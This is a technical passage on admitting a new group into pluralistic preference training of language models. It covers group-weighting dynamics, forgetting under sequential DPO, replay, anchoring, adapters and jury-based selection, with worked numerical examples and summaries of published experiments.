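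None of these experiments added a group partway through training. Suppose a developer has trained on groups A, B and C for 1,000 steps with the DPO loss and a step size of 0.01, and each group has accumulated a loss of 600. If D joins with an accumulated loss of zero, each earlier group has e⁶ (about 400) times D's weight, and D's share of the total weight is less than 0.1%.

D can catch up only by having a higher loss than the others. If its loss is 0.9 per comparison and theirs is 0.6, the gap closes after about 2,000 steps. Catching up takes longer if the step size has shrunk. In the five-country test, the researchers halved the step size whenever progress stalled, and two halvings would stretch 2,000 steps to 8,000.

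If the code stores only the current weights, and not the accumulated losses, D's starting weight can cause problems. If it is zero, it stays at zero because the updates only multiply it. If it is 1 and the three existing weights already sum to one, D immediately gets half of the total.

The method's convergence guarantee doesn't cover adding a group during training. Ramesh and colleagues proved that after T steps, the average of all the models produced so far has a worst-group loss within a constant times 1/√T of the best possible. The proof assumes a fixed list of groups, equal starting weights, and a convex, bounded loss, as when training adjusts only the final layer. If D joins after 10,000 of 12,000 steps, five-sixths of that average comes from models that never trained on D's data. The best possible worst-group loss has also changed, and the weights are no longer equal when D joins.

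A developer could restore the guarantee by keeping the model, resetting all the weights to be equal, and starting a new average. Even then, the constant in the guarantee depends on the size of the smallest group. If A, B and C have 1,650 comparisons each and D has 50, adding D multiplies the number of steps needed to reach the same bound by at least 33. This reflects a real problem with small groups, although bounds like this are usually pessimistic.

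### Why a small group's weight is noisy

D has 50 of the 5,000 comparisons, so its losses are multiplied by 100. At a step size of 0.01, one comparison with a loss of 0.7 multiplies D's weight by e^0.7, which is about 2. If all four groups started at 25%, D's weight would rise to 40% in one step. The same loss on a comparison from A would move A's weight from 25% to 25.4%.

The doublings even out on average, because D comes up only once every 100 steps and the other groups' weights grow in between. But D's weight depends heavily on how often D happens to come up. Over 1,000 steps, D should come up about ten times, give or take three. If every group's loss stayed at 0.7, this variation alone would typically multiply or divide D's weight by about nine, compared with about 1.4 for A. In a real run, the effect is somewhat smaller, because a group with a high weight gets more training and its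 loss falls.

Bad labels do more damage. Suppose the model gives a 95% chance to the answer that D's members prefer, but an annotator clicked the wrong one. The loss on that comparison is 3, which multiplies D's weight by 20 and raises its share of the total weight from 25% to 87%. The algorithm then trains on the wrong answer with the gradient multiplied by 87. The effect lasts because the weights depend on all past losses. If D's loss were 0.1 below every other group's from then on, it would take about 2,900 steps to cancel the part of the jump caused by the error.

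A newly sampled group is especially exposed to this because it has few comparisons, so each mistake has more effect, and its annotators may be new to the task or working from translated instructions. Some disagreement is also unavoidable, since people often change their answers when asked the same moral question again.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, showed how sensitive this kind of training is to bad data. They studied a related method that has no group labels and concentrates on whichever examples have the highest loss. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the method's accuracy fluctuated during training and stayed below that of ordinary training. They then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples, dropping the 200 that an ordinary model fitted worst in each of five rounds, and the method became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20%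 of the remaining labels at random, the instability came back, while ordinary training was barely affected.

### Starting weights for late arrivals

Online learning has a good way to keep newcomers from starting far behind. In the standard setting, a forecaster combines the predictions of several experts and shifts weight towards those with low losses. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) extends this setting to allow new experts to arrive at any time. Its GrowingHedge algorithm treats a newcomer as if its past loss were the same as the forecaster's, so the newcomer gets neither credit nor blame for the rounds it missed.

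If the designer gives each expert i a starting weight πᵢ, the algorithm guarantees that, from the expert's arrival onwards,

forecaster's total loss − expert i's total loss ≤ (1/η) × log( (sum of all the π's) / πᵢ )

The left-hand side is the forecaster's regret for not having followed that expert. With four experts and equal starting weights, the right-hand side is (log 4)/η, or about 1.4/η, whether the fourth expert arrived in round 2 or round 10,000.

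Mourtada and Maillard also give a simpler version that suits group weights well. The new group gets its share of the starting weights, and the earlier weights all shrink by the same factor to make room. For example, if A, B and C have weights of 60%, 30% and 10% when D joins, D gets 25% and the others drop to 45%, 22.5% and 7.5%. Unlike resetting every weight, this keeps the information gained during training about which earlier group is worst served.

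The guarantee doesn't apply exactly to group weighting. Group weighting gives more weight to groups with high losses, so the signs flip, but that is easy to handle. More importantly, the proof requires a loss with a particular curvature, while the payoff in group weighting is a plain weighted sum. Mourtada and Maillard expect that similar bounds would hold for other convex, bounded losses if the step size varied over time. The bound still shows how much a small starting share matters. With a share of 0.08%, as in the example above, log(1/share) is 7.1, five times as large as with a share of a quarter.

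Another of their algorithms moves a small fraction of the total weight back to the starting weights in every round. With four groups, moving 4% would keep each group's weight at 1% or more. This helps if an earlier group's weight would otherwise have fallen close to zero by the time D's arrival makes that group the worst served.

### Smoothing and caps

Even with a good starting value, the new group's weight can jump during training. One remedy is to draw equally often from every group and drop the factor N/N_g. A loss of 0.7 then raises D's weight by 0.7% instead of doubling it. Ramesh and colleagues also analyse this variant, and its error bound doesn't depend on the size of the smallest group. They preferred to draw in proportion to size because they found it the most numerically stable of the strategies they studied, but equal draws seem better for a group as small as D because they prevent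 these large jumps. The drawback is that each of D's 50 comparisons comes up every 200 steps instead of every 5,000, so the model will probably memorise them sooner.

Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, add several other safeguards:

- **Smoothing.** The update uses a running average of each group's loss. Each new loss counts for 30% of the average early in training and 3% by the end. If D's average is 0.7, a mislabelled comparison with a loss of 3 raises it to 1.39 at the 30% setting, but only to 0.77 at the 3% setting.
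- **Relative losses.** The algorithm divides each running average by the mean across the groups in the current batch, so high losses from early in training don't dominate later updates.
- **Capped multipliers.** The weights don't multiply the training loss directly. A group with an equal share or less trains at the normal strength, and a group with more gets a boost of up to a fixed cap, between 10 and 30 in their experiments.
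- **A warm-up.** The first of three passes through the data is ordinary training, and adaptive weighting starts with the second.

They tested the method on four Llama models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, that labelled messages between patients and clinicians. The groups were nine types of communication, such as giving information or sharing a decision. With standard group weighting, which uses the same kind of multiplicative update as Ramesh and colleagues, the three smaller models scored an average of 1.9 points lower on the main accuracy score than with ordinary fine-tuning. With the safeguards, the three larger models scored 1.1 to 2.2 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, and the smallest was level.

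When the researchers removed one safeguard at a time from the 3-billion-parameter model, the cap mattered most. The full method gained 1.1 points over ordinary fine-tuning, but without the cap it did 0.6 points worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Without smoothing, the gain almost disappeared. These differences are small and come from one task with a fixed list of groups. Fodeh and colleagues suggest using the method for preference training, but they didn't test that.

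The running average starts at a group's first loss, which needs changing for a group that joins late. If D's first comparison is mislabelled, the average starts at 3, and at the 3% setting it would then take 23 more of D's comparisons to remove half of the error. It would be safer to start from D's average loss over all 50 of its comparisons, which takes little compute.

The cap's effect also depends on group size if the developer draws comparisons in proportion to size. D then supplies 1% of the data, and a cap of 15 limits its effective weight to 13%. In the running example, x could reach only about 0.44, well short of the worst-case value of 0.55. If the developer draws equally from each group, even a cap of 3 lets x reach 0.55. A developer who promises D the worst-case rule and then caps its multiplier should check that x can still reach the worst-case value.

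### Trimming outliers

DORO's remedy was to ignore the small fraction of each batch with the highest losses, on the grounds that many of these examples are errors. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 66% to 72% for one version of the method. It also cut the typical swing in average accuracy between passes through the data from 11.5 points to 4. Ignoring 0.5% of examples worked best, and ignoring too many lowered accuracy.

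Trimming is riskier when a group has just joined. The model hasn't learned D's preferences yet, so D's honest choices also have high losses. If the developer trims the 1% of all 5,000 comparisons with the highest losses, the 50 removed could be D's entire dataset. Trimming within each group avoids this, but 1% of D's 50 comparisons is less than one. Zhai and colleagues left the extension to labelled groups for future work. With so little data, it is probably better to show the highest-loss comparisons to other members of D and keep the ones they agree with.

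*Contextures* (Zhai, 2025), a doctoral thesis by DORO's first author, also gives reason to doubt the whole approach. It concludes that heuristics such as reweighting usually don't work as expected when a model is used on data that differ from its training data. Group weighting can't replace collecting more comparisons from D. Going from 50 to 500 comparisons would cut the scaling factor from 100 to about 11, and one comparison with a loss of 0.7 would then raise D's weight by 8% instead of doubling it.

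### A sequence for adding the group

Nobody seems to have tested these remedies together on preference data with a group that joins late, so the following order is a judgment based on the evidence above.

1. Collect a few hundred comparisons from D if possible. Have a second member check a sample of them, and set some aside for measuring the loss.
2. Train for a while with fixed weights, giving D its planned starting share and keeping the earlier groups' data in the mix. At first D's loss is high partly because the model has never seen its data, and adaptive weights would treat that as a sign of lasting bad service.
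3. Turn on adaptive weighting once D's loss on the comparisons set aside stops falling quickly. Start D at one share among equals, and shrink the other weights by a common factor.
4. Draw equally from all the groups, update the weights from smoothed losses, and cap the multipliers. Choose the step size so that no single comparison can change a weight by more than a few per cent. Fodeh and colleagues recommend shrinking it in proportion to the number of groups, so going from three groups to four means cutting it by a quarter.
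5. When the weights settle, average them over the last part of the run, fix them at that average, and finish training. This removes the remaining noise from the final model.

If the warm-up is too short, the weights change in response to losses that would have fallen anyway, but if it is too long, they have no time to change. In one of Fodeh and colleagues' runs with nine groups, the settings were so conservative that every weight ended between 9% and 11%, which is practically the same as not using the method.

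A developer should plot each group's weight next to its loss on held-out comparisons, because a weight near zero is a problem only if that group's loss is among the highest. A useful summary of the weights is the effective number of groups, exp(−Σ α log α), where α is each group's weight. It equals 4 when four groups have equal weights and 2 when two groups have half each. Fodeh and colleagues treat a rapid fall in this number as a warning, and in their most extreme run two of nine groups held more than 94% of the weight. But the exact worst-case rule can legitimately give most groups no weight, as it does for B and C in the running example.

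| What the curves show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| D's weight stays near zero although its loss is the highest | D started too far behind, or the step size has shrunk | Give D a new starting share and restore the step size |
| D's weight jumps whenever one of its comparisons comes up | The factor N/N_g is too large | Draw equally from each group, smooth the losses |
| Nearly all the weight swings back and forth between two groups | The step size is too large | Reduce it, or average the weights over time |
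| All the weights stay near their starting values while the losses differ | The step size is too small, or the warm-up was too long | Increase the step size, or start adapting earlier |
| D's training loss falls but its held-out loss rises | The model is memorising D's few comparisons | Collect more data, use stronger weight decay |
| D's weight keeps rising but its held-out loss doesn't fall | Wrong labels, or disagreement within D that no policy can remove | Recheck the comparisons, measure excess loss instead |

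Weight decay, which penalises large parameter values, matters more here than in ordinary training because a high group weight makes memorising easier. When Fodeh and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1, validation loss fell for all nine groups.

The last row of the table is the hardest to diagnose because wrong labels and real disagreement produce the same curve. Asking D's members the same questions again helps distinguish the two causes. If they mostly reverse their earlier choices, the labels were probably careless, but if they repeat those choices and still disagree with each other, D may be two groups.

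## Retraining the model without forgetting earlier groups

The training sequence above includes the earlier groups' comparisons while the model learns from D. Training the current model on D's 50 comparisons alone would take less compute, and sometimes it is the only option because the developer has deleted the earlier data or lost permission to use it. This usually causes forgetting, where the model ends up serving the earlier groups worse than the combination rule calls for.

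### Why training on one group overwrites the others

In the running example, the averaging rule set x to 0.345 before D joined. Suppose each training step on D's data closes a tenth of the remaining gap between x and the 0.9 that D wants. After one step x is 0.40, about where averaging over all four groups would put it. After five steps it has passed the worst-case value of 0.55, and after 20 it is 0.83. D's loss can't be used to decide when to stop, because it has no term for A, B or C.

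A language model has billions of parameters where the example has one, but the groups still share them. For a small training step on D's data, another group's loss changes by about

−(step size) × (that group's gradient · D's gradient)

A gradient lists the slope of a group's loss for every parameter, and the dot means multiplying two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. Training on D helps the other group if their gradients point in similar directions and hurts it if they point in opposite directions. In the example, C gains until x passes 0.5 and then loses.

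The type of training also affects how much of the earlier fit survives. Imitation training pulls the model towards the answers in the new data, whatever it did before. DPO does the same if the developer keeps the original model as the reference, because the best policy is then the original model adjusted only for D's preferences. In staged training, though, the developer usually makes the current model the new reference, which adds D's preferences to the earlier ones. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* that with perfect training at each stage, the final policy is the original one multiplied by a separate factor for each data source, so the order of the sources makes no difference.

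The number of raters in each stage makes no difference either, so D's ten raters have as much influence as the 100 earlier ones. Suppose 80 of the 100 earlier raters prefer answer y, while eight of D's ten prefer y′. The first stage raises the log odds of y by log(4)/β and the second lowers them by the same amount, so they return to their value before any preference training. A model trained jointly on all 110 raters, 82 of whom prefer y, would still give y almost every time at β = 0.1.

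The theorem also requires each source to determine the preferences on every prompt, which 50 comparisons can't do. To test how well it holds in practice, Tamine and colleagues divided a public dataset into nine sources and trained four small models on them in different orders. Changing the order altered the models' preferences by at most twice as much as repeating the same order with a different random seed. This is encouraging, but the same scoring system picked the better answer in all nine sources, so the sources conflicted much less than groups with different values would.

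### Separating forgetting from a fair loss

Group A's loss will rise when group D joins, even if training goes perfectly. To find out how much of the rise is due to forgetting, the developer can compare the model with one trained jointly on all the groups under the chosen rule. The table shows this comparison for the averaging rule.

| Group | Loss before D joins | Loss after joint training | Loss after training on D alone | Forgetting |
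|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.021 | 0.038 | 0.490 | 0.452 |
| B | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.160 | 0.149 |

A's loss rises by 0.469, of which 0.017 comes from admitting D and the remaining 0.452 is forgetting. Under the worst-case rule, A's loss should rise to 0.123, so the same model would show less forgetting, about 0.37. Comparing a group's loss before and after retraining isn't enough. For example, if C's loss had stayed at 0.024, C would seem to have lost nothing, but joint training would have cut its loss by more than half.

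Joint training also varies from run to run, so a small difference between the two models may be noise. Tamine and colleagues used a sensible check for this: they trained the joint model a few times with different seeds and counted only differences larger than those between the runs.

Most published experiments report only how much performance on earlier tasks changes after retraining. This change roughly measures forgetting when the tasks don't conflict, but when they do, it also includes the compromise that any single model would have to make.

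### What happened when preferences came in sequence

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on one preference objective and then on another. They tested four pairs of objectives, each in both orders, and reset the reference model to the current model at the start of each stage. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model's preference for the better answer was stronger than the original model's. A score of 50% means no net change.

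| First objective | Second objective | Accuracy on the first, after stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (HH-RLHF) | Helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Helpful (HH-RLHF) | Harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| Helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% |
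| Instruction following | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| Honesty | Instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

Accuracy did not fall back to 50% on any objective. Instruction following and honesty helped each other, because the same answers tended to be good at both. Training on instruction following alone raised accuracy on honesty to 84%. The strength of the signal also mattered. In PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless answers were easy to tell apart, and the preference for them survived a second stage of training, while the weaker preference for helpfulness did not.

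The first two rows suggest that some of the damage was avoidable. Training on harmlessness first left the model at 61.4% on harmlessness and 57.8% on helpfulness. The opposite order left it worse on both, at 59.7% and 55.4%. A fair compromise between two objectives shouldn't leave both worse off than another available compromise. The gaps are only about two points, though, and each order had only one training run.

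Averages hid some of the change. Training on harmlessness after helpfulness in PKU-SafeRLHF raised the average helpfulness margin (how far the model favoured the better answer, relative to the original model) from 0.62 to 1.23, but accuracy fell by ten points because a minority of pairs gained a lot while many others got worse. In HH-RLHF, the same order did the most damage to the pairs on which the model had been most confident.

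Bhandari and colleagues also looked for the conflict described by the gradient formula and found almost none. The cosine between the two objectives' gradients, which is −1 for exact opposites and +1 for perfect agreement, stayed between −0.007 and 0.028. They suggest that the model drifts when it is no longer trained on the earlier data, even if the new training doesn't directly oppose the earlier preferences. But they took only five to eight measurements per run, and noise in the gradients pulls the cosine towards zero, so they could have missed a mild conflict. The objectives also differed partly in their prompts, whereas two groups that give opposite answers to the same prompt would produce opposing gradients on that prompt.

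### LifeAlign and its baselines

In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on a longer sequence of six preference datasets, one after another, covering conversation, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Another language model graded the answers out of 100. The table shows the average grade on all six tasks at the end, and how much the earlier tasks' grades had changed since the model first learned them.

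| Method | Final grade | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| Penalty on changing important parameters (EWC) | 46.2 | −11.8 |
| Replay | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| Learned prompts, model mostly frozen (L2P) | 34.0 | +3.3 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| Joint training on all six | 57.0 | not applicable |
| A separate model for each task | 54.8 | not applicable |

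The joint model scored slightly higher than six separate models, so these tasks hardly interfered with one another, and forgetting accounts for almost all of the 17-point gap between plain sequential training and joint training. A developer can't judge a method by forgetting alone. L2P showed no forgetting but had the lowest score in the table because it had learned so little.

LifeAlign combines replay with two other techniques. The first multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by (1 − σ(r))², where σ(r) is the probability the model gives to the correct ordering. A pair at 50% keeps a quarter of its loss and one at 90% keeps a hundredth, so training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong. After each task, the second technique compares the new parameter update with those from earlier tasks and halves the part that lies in the same directions. Removing the first technique lowered performance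 by 1.8 points, and removing the second lowered it by 5.6.

That second technique is risky for a new group. If D's update would exactly reverse something the model learned from A, B and C, LifeAlign halves it. With six compatible tasks, this mostly removes accidental damage, but when groups disagree, the removed part could be D's real disagreement with the others. Li and colleagues' tests can't distinguish accidental damage from disagreement. The advantage over plain replay also varies by model: 8.3 points on Qwen, 3.5 on Llama and 0.7 on Mistral.

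### Reinforcement learning forgets less, which can hurt a newcomer

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared imitation training with reinforcement learning on new tasks in mathematics, science and tool use. They trained dozens of versions of a three-billion-parameter model so they could compare ones that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning left earlier abilities almost unchanged, while models trained by imitation lost some of them to reach the same level.

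Shenfeld and colleagues explain forgetting by the KL distance between the new and old policies, measured on the new task's prompts. In a small image-classification experiment, this distance alone accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across imitation training and reinforcement learning. For the language models, it accounted for 71%. Reinforcement learning trains on answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the old policy. When they built imitation data that kept the distance as small as possible, imitation training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

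This gives a developer a warning signal that needs none of the earlier groups' data. But a maths problem has many acceptable solutions, some of them close to what the model would have written anyway. If D wants a different answer to a question that A also asks, the policy has to change, and a small distance may only mean that it hasn't learned what D wants. Reinforcement learning also can't reward an answer that the model never samples. In the earlier example of a hundred raters and ten dissenters, pooled training left the newcomers' answer with a probability of about one in ten billion, so a method that learns only from the model's own samples would practically never encounter it.

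Forgetting in commercial practice may be milder than the experiments suggest. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compared models before and after further training for almost 30 combinations of model and training method. It counted the questions that a model answered correctly before and got wrong afterwards, then corrected for guessing, since a model guessing at random on two-option questions would seem to "forget" 25% of them. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. It was worse in models trained on a narrow range of data, as a model trained only on D would be. It was also worse for questions about culture, which may matter to groups whose customs rarely appear in the training data.

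Harmon and colleagues saw similar amounts of forgetting under imitation and reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues. Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison is better controlled, because the released models that Harmon and colleagues studied also differed in their data and in how much they had learned. Both studies measured knowledge and skills, but not whose preferences the model followed.

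### Sequences made of groups of people

So far, few papers in this literature train a model on one human group after another. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists continual learning for pluralistic alignment as future work. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, reported in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They used American survey questions that most Democrats answered one way and most Republicans another, and trained a Llama model on mixtures ranging from all Republican to all Democratic answers. They then retrained each resulting model on each mixture to see how much of the preference from its first training remained.

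The answer depended heavily on the method:

- After a second round of imitation training, the first preference hardly mattered. Every model reached an even balance when the second dataset was between 40% and 60% Democratic.
- After DPO, much of the first preference remained. A balanced second dataset left the models close to where they had started, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of the other party's answers to reach balance.
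- After reinforcement learning, the results were similar to DPO's, except that from the most extreme starting point no mixture restored the balance. Paths that used both DPO and reinforcement learning were worse at removing the first preference.

This is roughly what the theory predicts. Imitation training moves the model toward the proportions in the latest data. DPO with a moving reference shifts the model's existing proportions, and evenly split data produce no shift. So if a developer trains on D alone, imitation puts the earlier groups at risk. If the developer instead continues from the current model with DPO on balanced data, the newcomer may get less than its share, because balanced data don't remove the earlier groups' head start.

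A new group's gains may also be easy to undo. Liu and colleagues trained each of their models further, towards the party it currently favoured less. In the three-stage versions, this flipped 62% to 83% of the model's answers when the later stages had reversed its first preference, compared with 25% to 28% when they had preserved it. The difference was smaller with only two stages. If D's preferences reverse earlier ones, the next unrelated update could undo the model's training on D more easily than its training on A.

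The experiment is a limited guide because it used two groups at a time, reduced each to its majority answer, and included only questions on which they disagreed. Real groups agree on most prompts, and for those prompts Bhandari and colleagues' results on compatible objectives may be a better guide.

In image recognition, *Domain-Incremental Continual Learning for Mitigating Bias* (2021) trained models to recognise facial expressions for one racial group after another, and all of them forgot earlier groups. A simple replay method was the most accurate for the first two groups in the sequence, but it was less fair across all the groups than other continual-learning methods. *Time to Fake It* (2026) trained deepfake detectors on eleven datasets in turn, and found that unfairness between demographic groups could grow a lot even where overall accuracy had fallen little. One way this can happen,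 according to *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting* (2024), is that new data do the most harm to an earlier group whose data look similar. By that logic, admitting Norwegian speakers would put Danish speakers at more risk than Icelandic speakers, since written Danish and Norwegian are so close. Every image in these tasks has a correct label, so any loss for an earlier group is a failure, but some loss may be fair when a model is learning preferences.

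### Retraining on everyone's data

The cleanest remedy is to go back to the model as it was before preference training and retrain it on all groups' data together. No group gets a head start, and the group weights have the effect the developer intends. However, this requires all the old data, and each retraining takes more compute than the last. If 20 groups of equal size join one at a time, retraining on everything each time processes 210 groups' worth of data, compared with 20 for training on each group once.

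Many developers still have enough computing power to retrain on all groups' data together. Bhandari and colleagues ran each of their larger training stages, with up to 9,000 comparisons, on a single graphics card. Preference datasets are small compared with the text a model first learns from, so a developer with 5,000 comparisons has little reason to train in sequence to save computing time. Sequential training makes more sense when the preference stage involves long reinforcement-learning runs or when the old data are no longer available.

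Another drawback of starting again is that random variation in training will make the new model differ from the old one in many small ways unrelated to D. Users who have built routines around the assistant may notice those differences more than the intended one.

### Replay

Replay mixes a sample of the earlier groups' data into training on the new group. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) mixed 500 stored examples with 5,000 new ones. Li and colleagues kept a random 20% of the data from each finished task.

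Such ratios don't carry over to groups that disagree. A few old examples can be enough when tasks are compatible, but when groups want different answers, each group's share of the training examples acts as its weight. With ten examples from D for every old one, the averaging rule would put x at 0.85 instead of 0.395. To give D its population share of 9%, the developer would need 500 old comparisons alongside D's 50, or a smaller sample of old comparisons, each counted several times.

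It also matters which examples are kept once the store is full. Li and colleagues delete the oldest ones, so the first groups to join would be the first to lose their protection. *FairDD* (2024), which trained a system for diagnosing skin disease on one demographic group after another, instead gives every example the same chance of being kept, which leaves small groups with very few. A store of 500 drawn this way from 5,000 comparisons would hold about five of D's 50, so the model could forget D when a fifth group joins. A fixed minimum for each group would avoid this, and for a group as small as D it makes sense to keep all 50.

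Unrepresentative samples can also distort the model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado wanted to preserve safe behaviour while training Mistral-7B on code, German summaries and science questions. Their stored examples were 70% harmful requests with refusals and 30% harmless requests with helpful answers. After training on these, the success rate of harmful requests was 51 points lower than in the original model, but refusals of difficult harmless requests rose by 53 points. The model had learned new behaviour from the examples as well as keeping its old behaviour. If the stored data for group A come mainly from its most contentious prompts, replay could exaggerate A's views in the same way.

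Replay requires the developer to keep people's choices for years, possibly along with the prompts they wrote. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, counts privacy as an unresolved problem for replay, and Li and colleagues leave a version without stored data to future work. Raters who agreed to one round of training haven't necessarily agreed to later rounds, so a developer who plans to use replay should ask permission for those rounds when collecting the data. If people later withdraw their data and a group's sample becomes too small, the developer will have to collect new comparisons or accept that the next update may make the model fit that group less well.

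### Anchoring to the earlier policy

A developer without the old data can penalise the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. *BAPO* (2024) uses such a penalty to keep a model close to its base model, to limit forgetting as it adapts to one person's preferences. Li and colleagues compared replay with a related method that penalises changes to important weights, and found that replay did better.

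In the running example, the penalty would be λ(x − 0.345)² on top of D's loss. The best x is then

(0.9 + 0.345λ) / (1 + λ)

At λ = 10 this gives 0.395, exactly the size-weighted average, because there are ten earlier members for every new one. At λ = 50 it gives 0.356, and D has almost no effect. Anchoring favours the earlier groups because it treats their position as the default and penalises every departure from it, but the size of the advantage depends on λ. The right value changes with each arrival. If another ten people joined after D, λ should be 11, since the policy would already represent 110 people.

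The calculation works this neatly only because one number summarizes what the earlier groups want. A real policy doesn't record how strongly a group feels about each prompt, so the penalty is as strong for changes nobody would mind as for harmful ones. It would even apply to a change that helps C. Anchoring also can't reproduce the worst-case rule, which depends on the positions of the most extreme groups. Extremes of 0.2 and 0.5 produce the same policy, 0.35, as extremes of 0.3 and 0.4.

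Applying the penalty only to selected prompts helps. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a version that matches the original model's output probabilities only on the 500 stored examples. On Mistral, harmful requests succeeded 5 points less often than with the original model, and refusals of difficult harmless requests rose by 5 points. Ordinary sequential training had left both of their main models less safe than they started. A developer could keep the model close to its earlier outputs on prompts where D has no distinct preference, and let it change on the prompts that D named when it applied. The developer would need prompts and outputs, but no record of who chose what. This method also preserves any faults in the earlier policy, including neglect of groups that joined before D.

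### Adapters and merging

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains while leaving the original ones unchanged. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which amounted to about 1% of the model's parameters in Bhandari and colleagues' experiments. Adapters don't prevent forgetting by themselves. Earlier behaviour eroded when Bhandari and colleagues trained the same adapter in both stages, and also when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado merged each new adapter into the model.

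If each group has its own adapter that is never changed afterwards, adding a new group can't change the parameters of earlier ones. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) sets up this kind of training for 13 American demographic groups, with 30 comparisons per group on each question. The drawbacks are that groups learn less from one another, storage grows with each new group, and the system has to know which adapter to use for each person. An adapter for D also leaves the default that everyone shares unchanged. The next section covers the problems with methods that leave the shared model frozen.

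Merging tries to get back to one model by averaging parameters:

merged = α × (old model) + (1 − α) × (new model)

If x were the model's only parameter, merging the old policy at 0.345 with one trained on D alone would give the size-weighted average at α = 0.91. But in a large network, averaging the parameters of two models doesn't generally average their behaviour. Harmon and colleagues merged three pairs of models. For two pairs, including even a small share of the old model lowered performance, severely in one case. The third pair showed small overall gains with moderate forgetting. They note that they merged only two models at a time, while the more successful studies often merged eight or more, and that the models in their pairs may have drifted unusually far apart. Merging needs no stored data and is easy to try, so a developer may as well test it but shouldn't rely on it.

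### Whether the model can run out of room

Some losses come from limited capacity, where the model is too small to learn what every group wants but a larger one could. Capacity matters when the model can give different groups different answers, or when the groups ask about different things. Adding more can't settle a disagreement over a shared answer, because no single value of x would suit both A and D.

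The LifeAlign comparison of joint and separate training shows no sign of a limit with six tasks. None of these studies tested dozens of groups with different languages and customs.

Evidence is mixed on whether larger models forget less. Harmon and colleagues generally found that they do, but *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, cites an earlier experiment in which forgetting worsened as models grew from one to seven billion parameters. Larger models often start with more knowledge that can be lost, which may explain part of the difference.

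A developer can check for a capacity limit by training a larger model or adapter jointly on the same data with the same group weights. If every group's held-out loss falls, the old model was probably too small. If one group's loss falls only when another's rises, extra parameters won't help, and the developer has to adjust the group weights or give the groups different answers.

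## Adding a group without retraining the shared model

If the shared model stays frozen, training on group D can't overwrite what the model learned from A, B and C. D's preferences can instead affect the choice between finished answers, the text that the model reads before answering, or the rule that decides which model handles a request. All three methods avoid forgetting, but they can still leave an earlier group worse off.

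### A jury of small personal models

Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, Freedman's method for keeping up with changing values, acts on the choice between finished answers. It has three stages:

1. The developer collects comparisons from many people and learns a small number K of shared reward functions. Person n's reward for an answer y is w₁v₁(y) + … + w_Kv_K(y). The functions v are the same for everyone, and only the weights w differ. This is called a low-rank reward model.
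2. When a user asks something, the language model writes several candidate answers. A jury of these personal models ranks the candidates, and a voting rule picks the one that the user sees.
3. To admit new people, the developer asks them some of the original questions, keeps the shared functions fixed and fits only the new weights. The new personal models then join the pool of possible jurors.

With eight shared functions, adding a newcomer requires estimating only eight weights. Freedman cites an experiment in which ten comparisons were enough to infer a person's weights.

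Adding D doesn't change the earlier jurors' weights, so their rankings stay the same. The winning answer can still change because D's jurors also vote, but the developer can recount without them to see exactly which answers D changed. This comparison is much harder to make after retraining.

The jury can only choose from what the frozen model writes. If the model writes poor Norwegian, all the candidates will be in poor Norwegian. If none of the candidates suits D, D's votes can only go to the least bad one. Adding D's votes may also leave the outcome unchanged. In the running example, if the candidates are the four values that the groups want and each person has one juror, the head-to-head winner is the weighted median, which doesn't change when D arrives.

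### Three simulated centuries

Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The six shared functions were moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the average weights by hand. For example, three-quarters of the 16th-century people had average weights of −1.0 on equality and +1.2 on purity, while 70% of the 21st-century people had average weights of +1.2 on equality and −0.6 on purity.

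The fitted weights ranked 86% to 91% of pairs of test answers in the same order as the true weights, depending on the century. This was an easy test, because the simulated people's preferences depended only on the six functions.

Juries of 30 then chose among ten answers to each of three questions. They used four voting rules: plurality, which counts first-place votes; instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the answer with the fewest; Borda count; and Copeland's method, which counts head-to-head wins. The table identifies by number the answer that won most often over 200 random juries. The mixed juries had equal numbers of jurors from each century.

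| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 under plurality and runoff, 8 under Borda and Copeland |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9, but 1 under Borda | 4 under plurality and runoff, 6 under Borda and Copeland |
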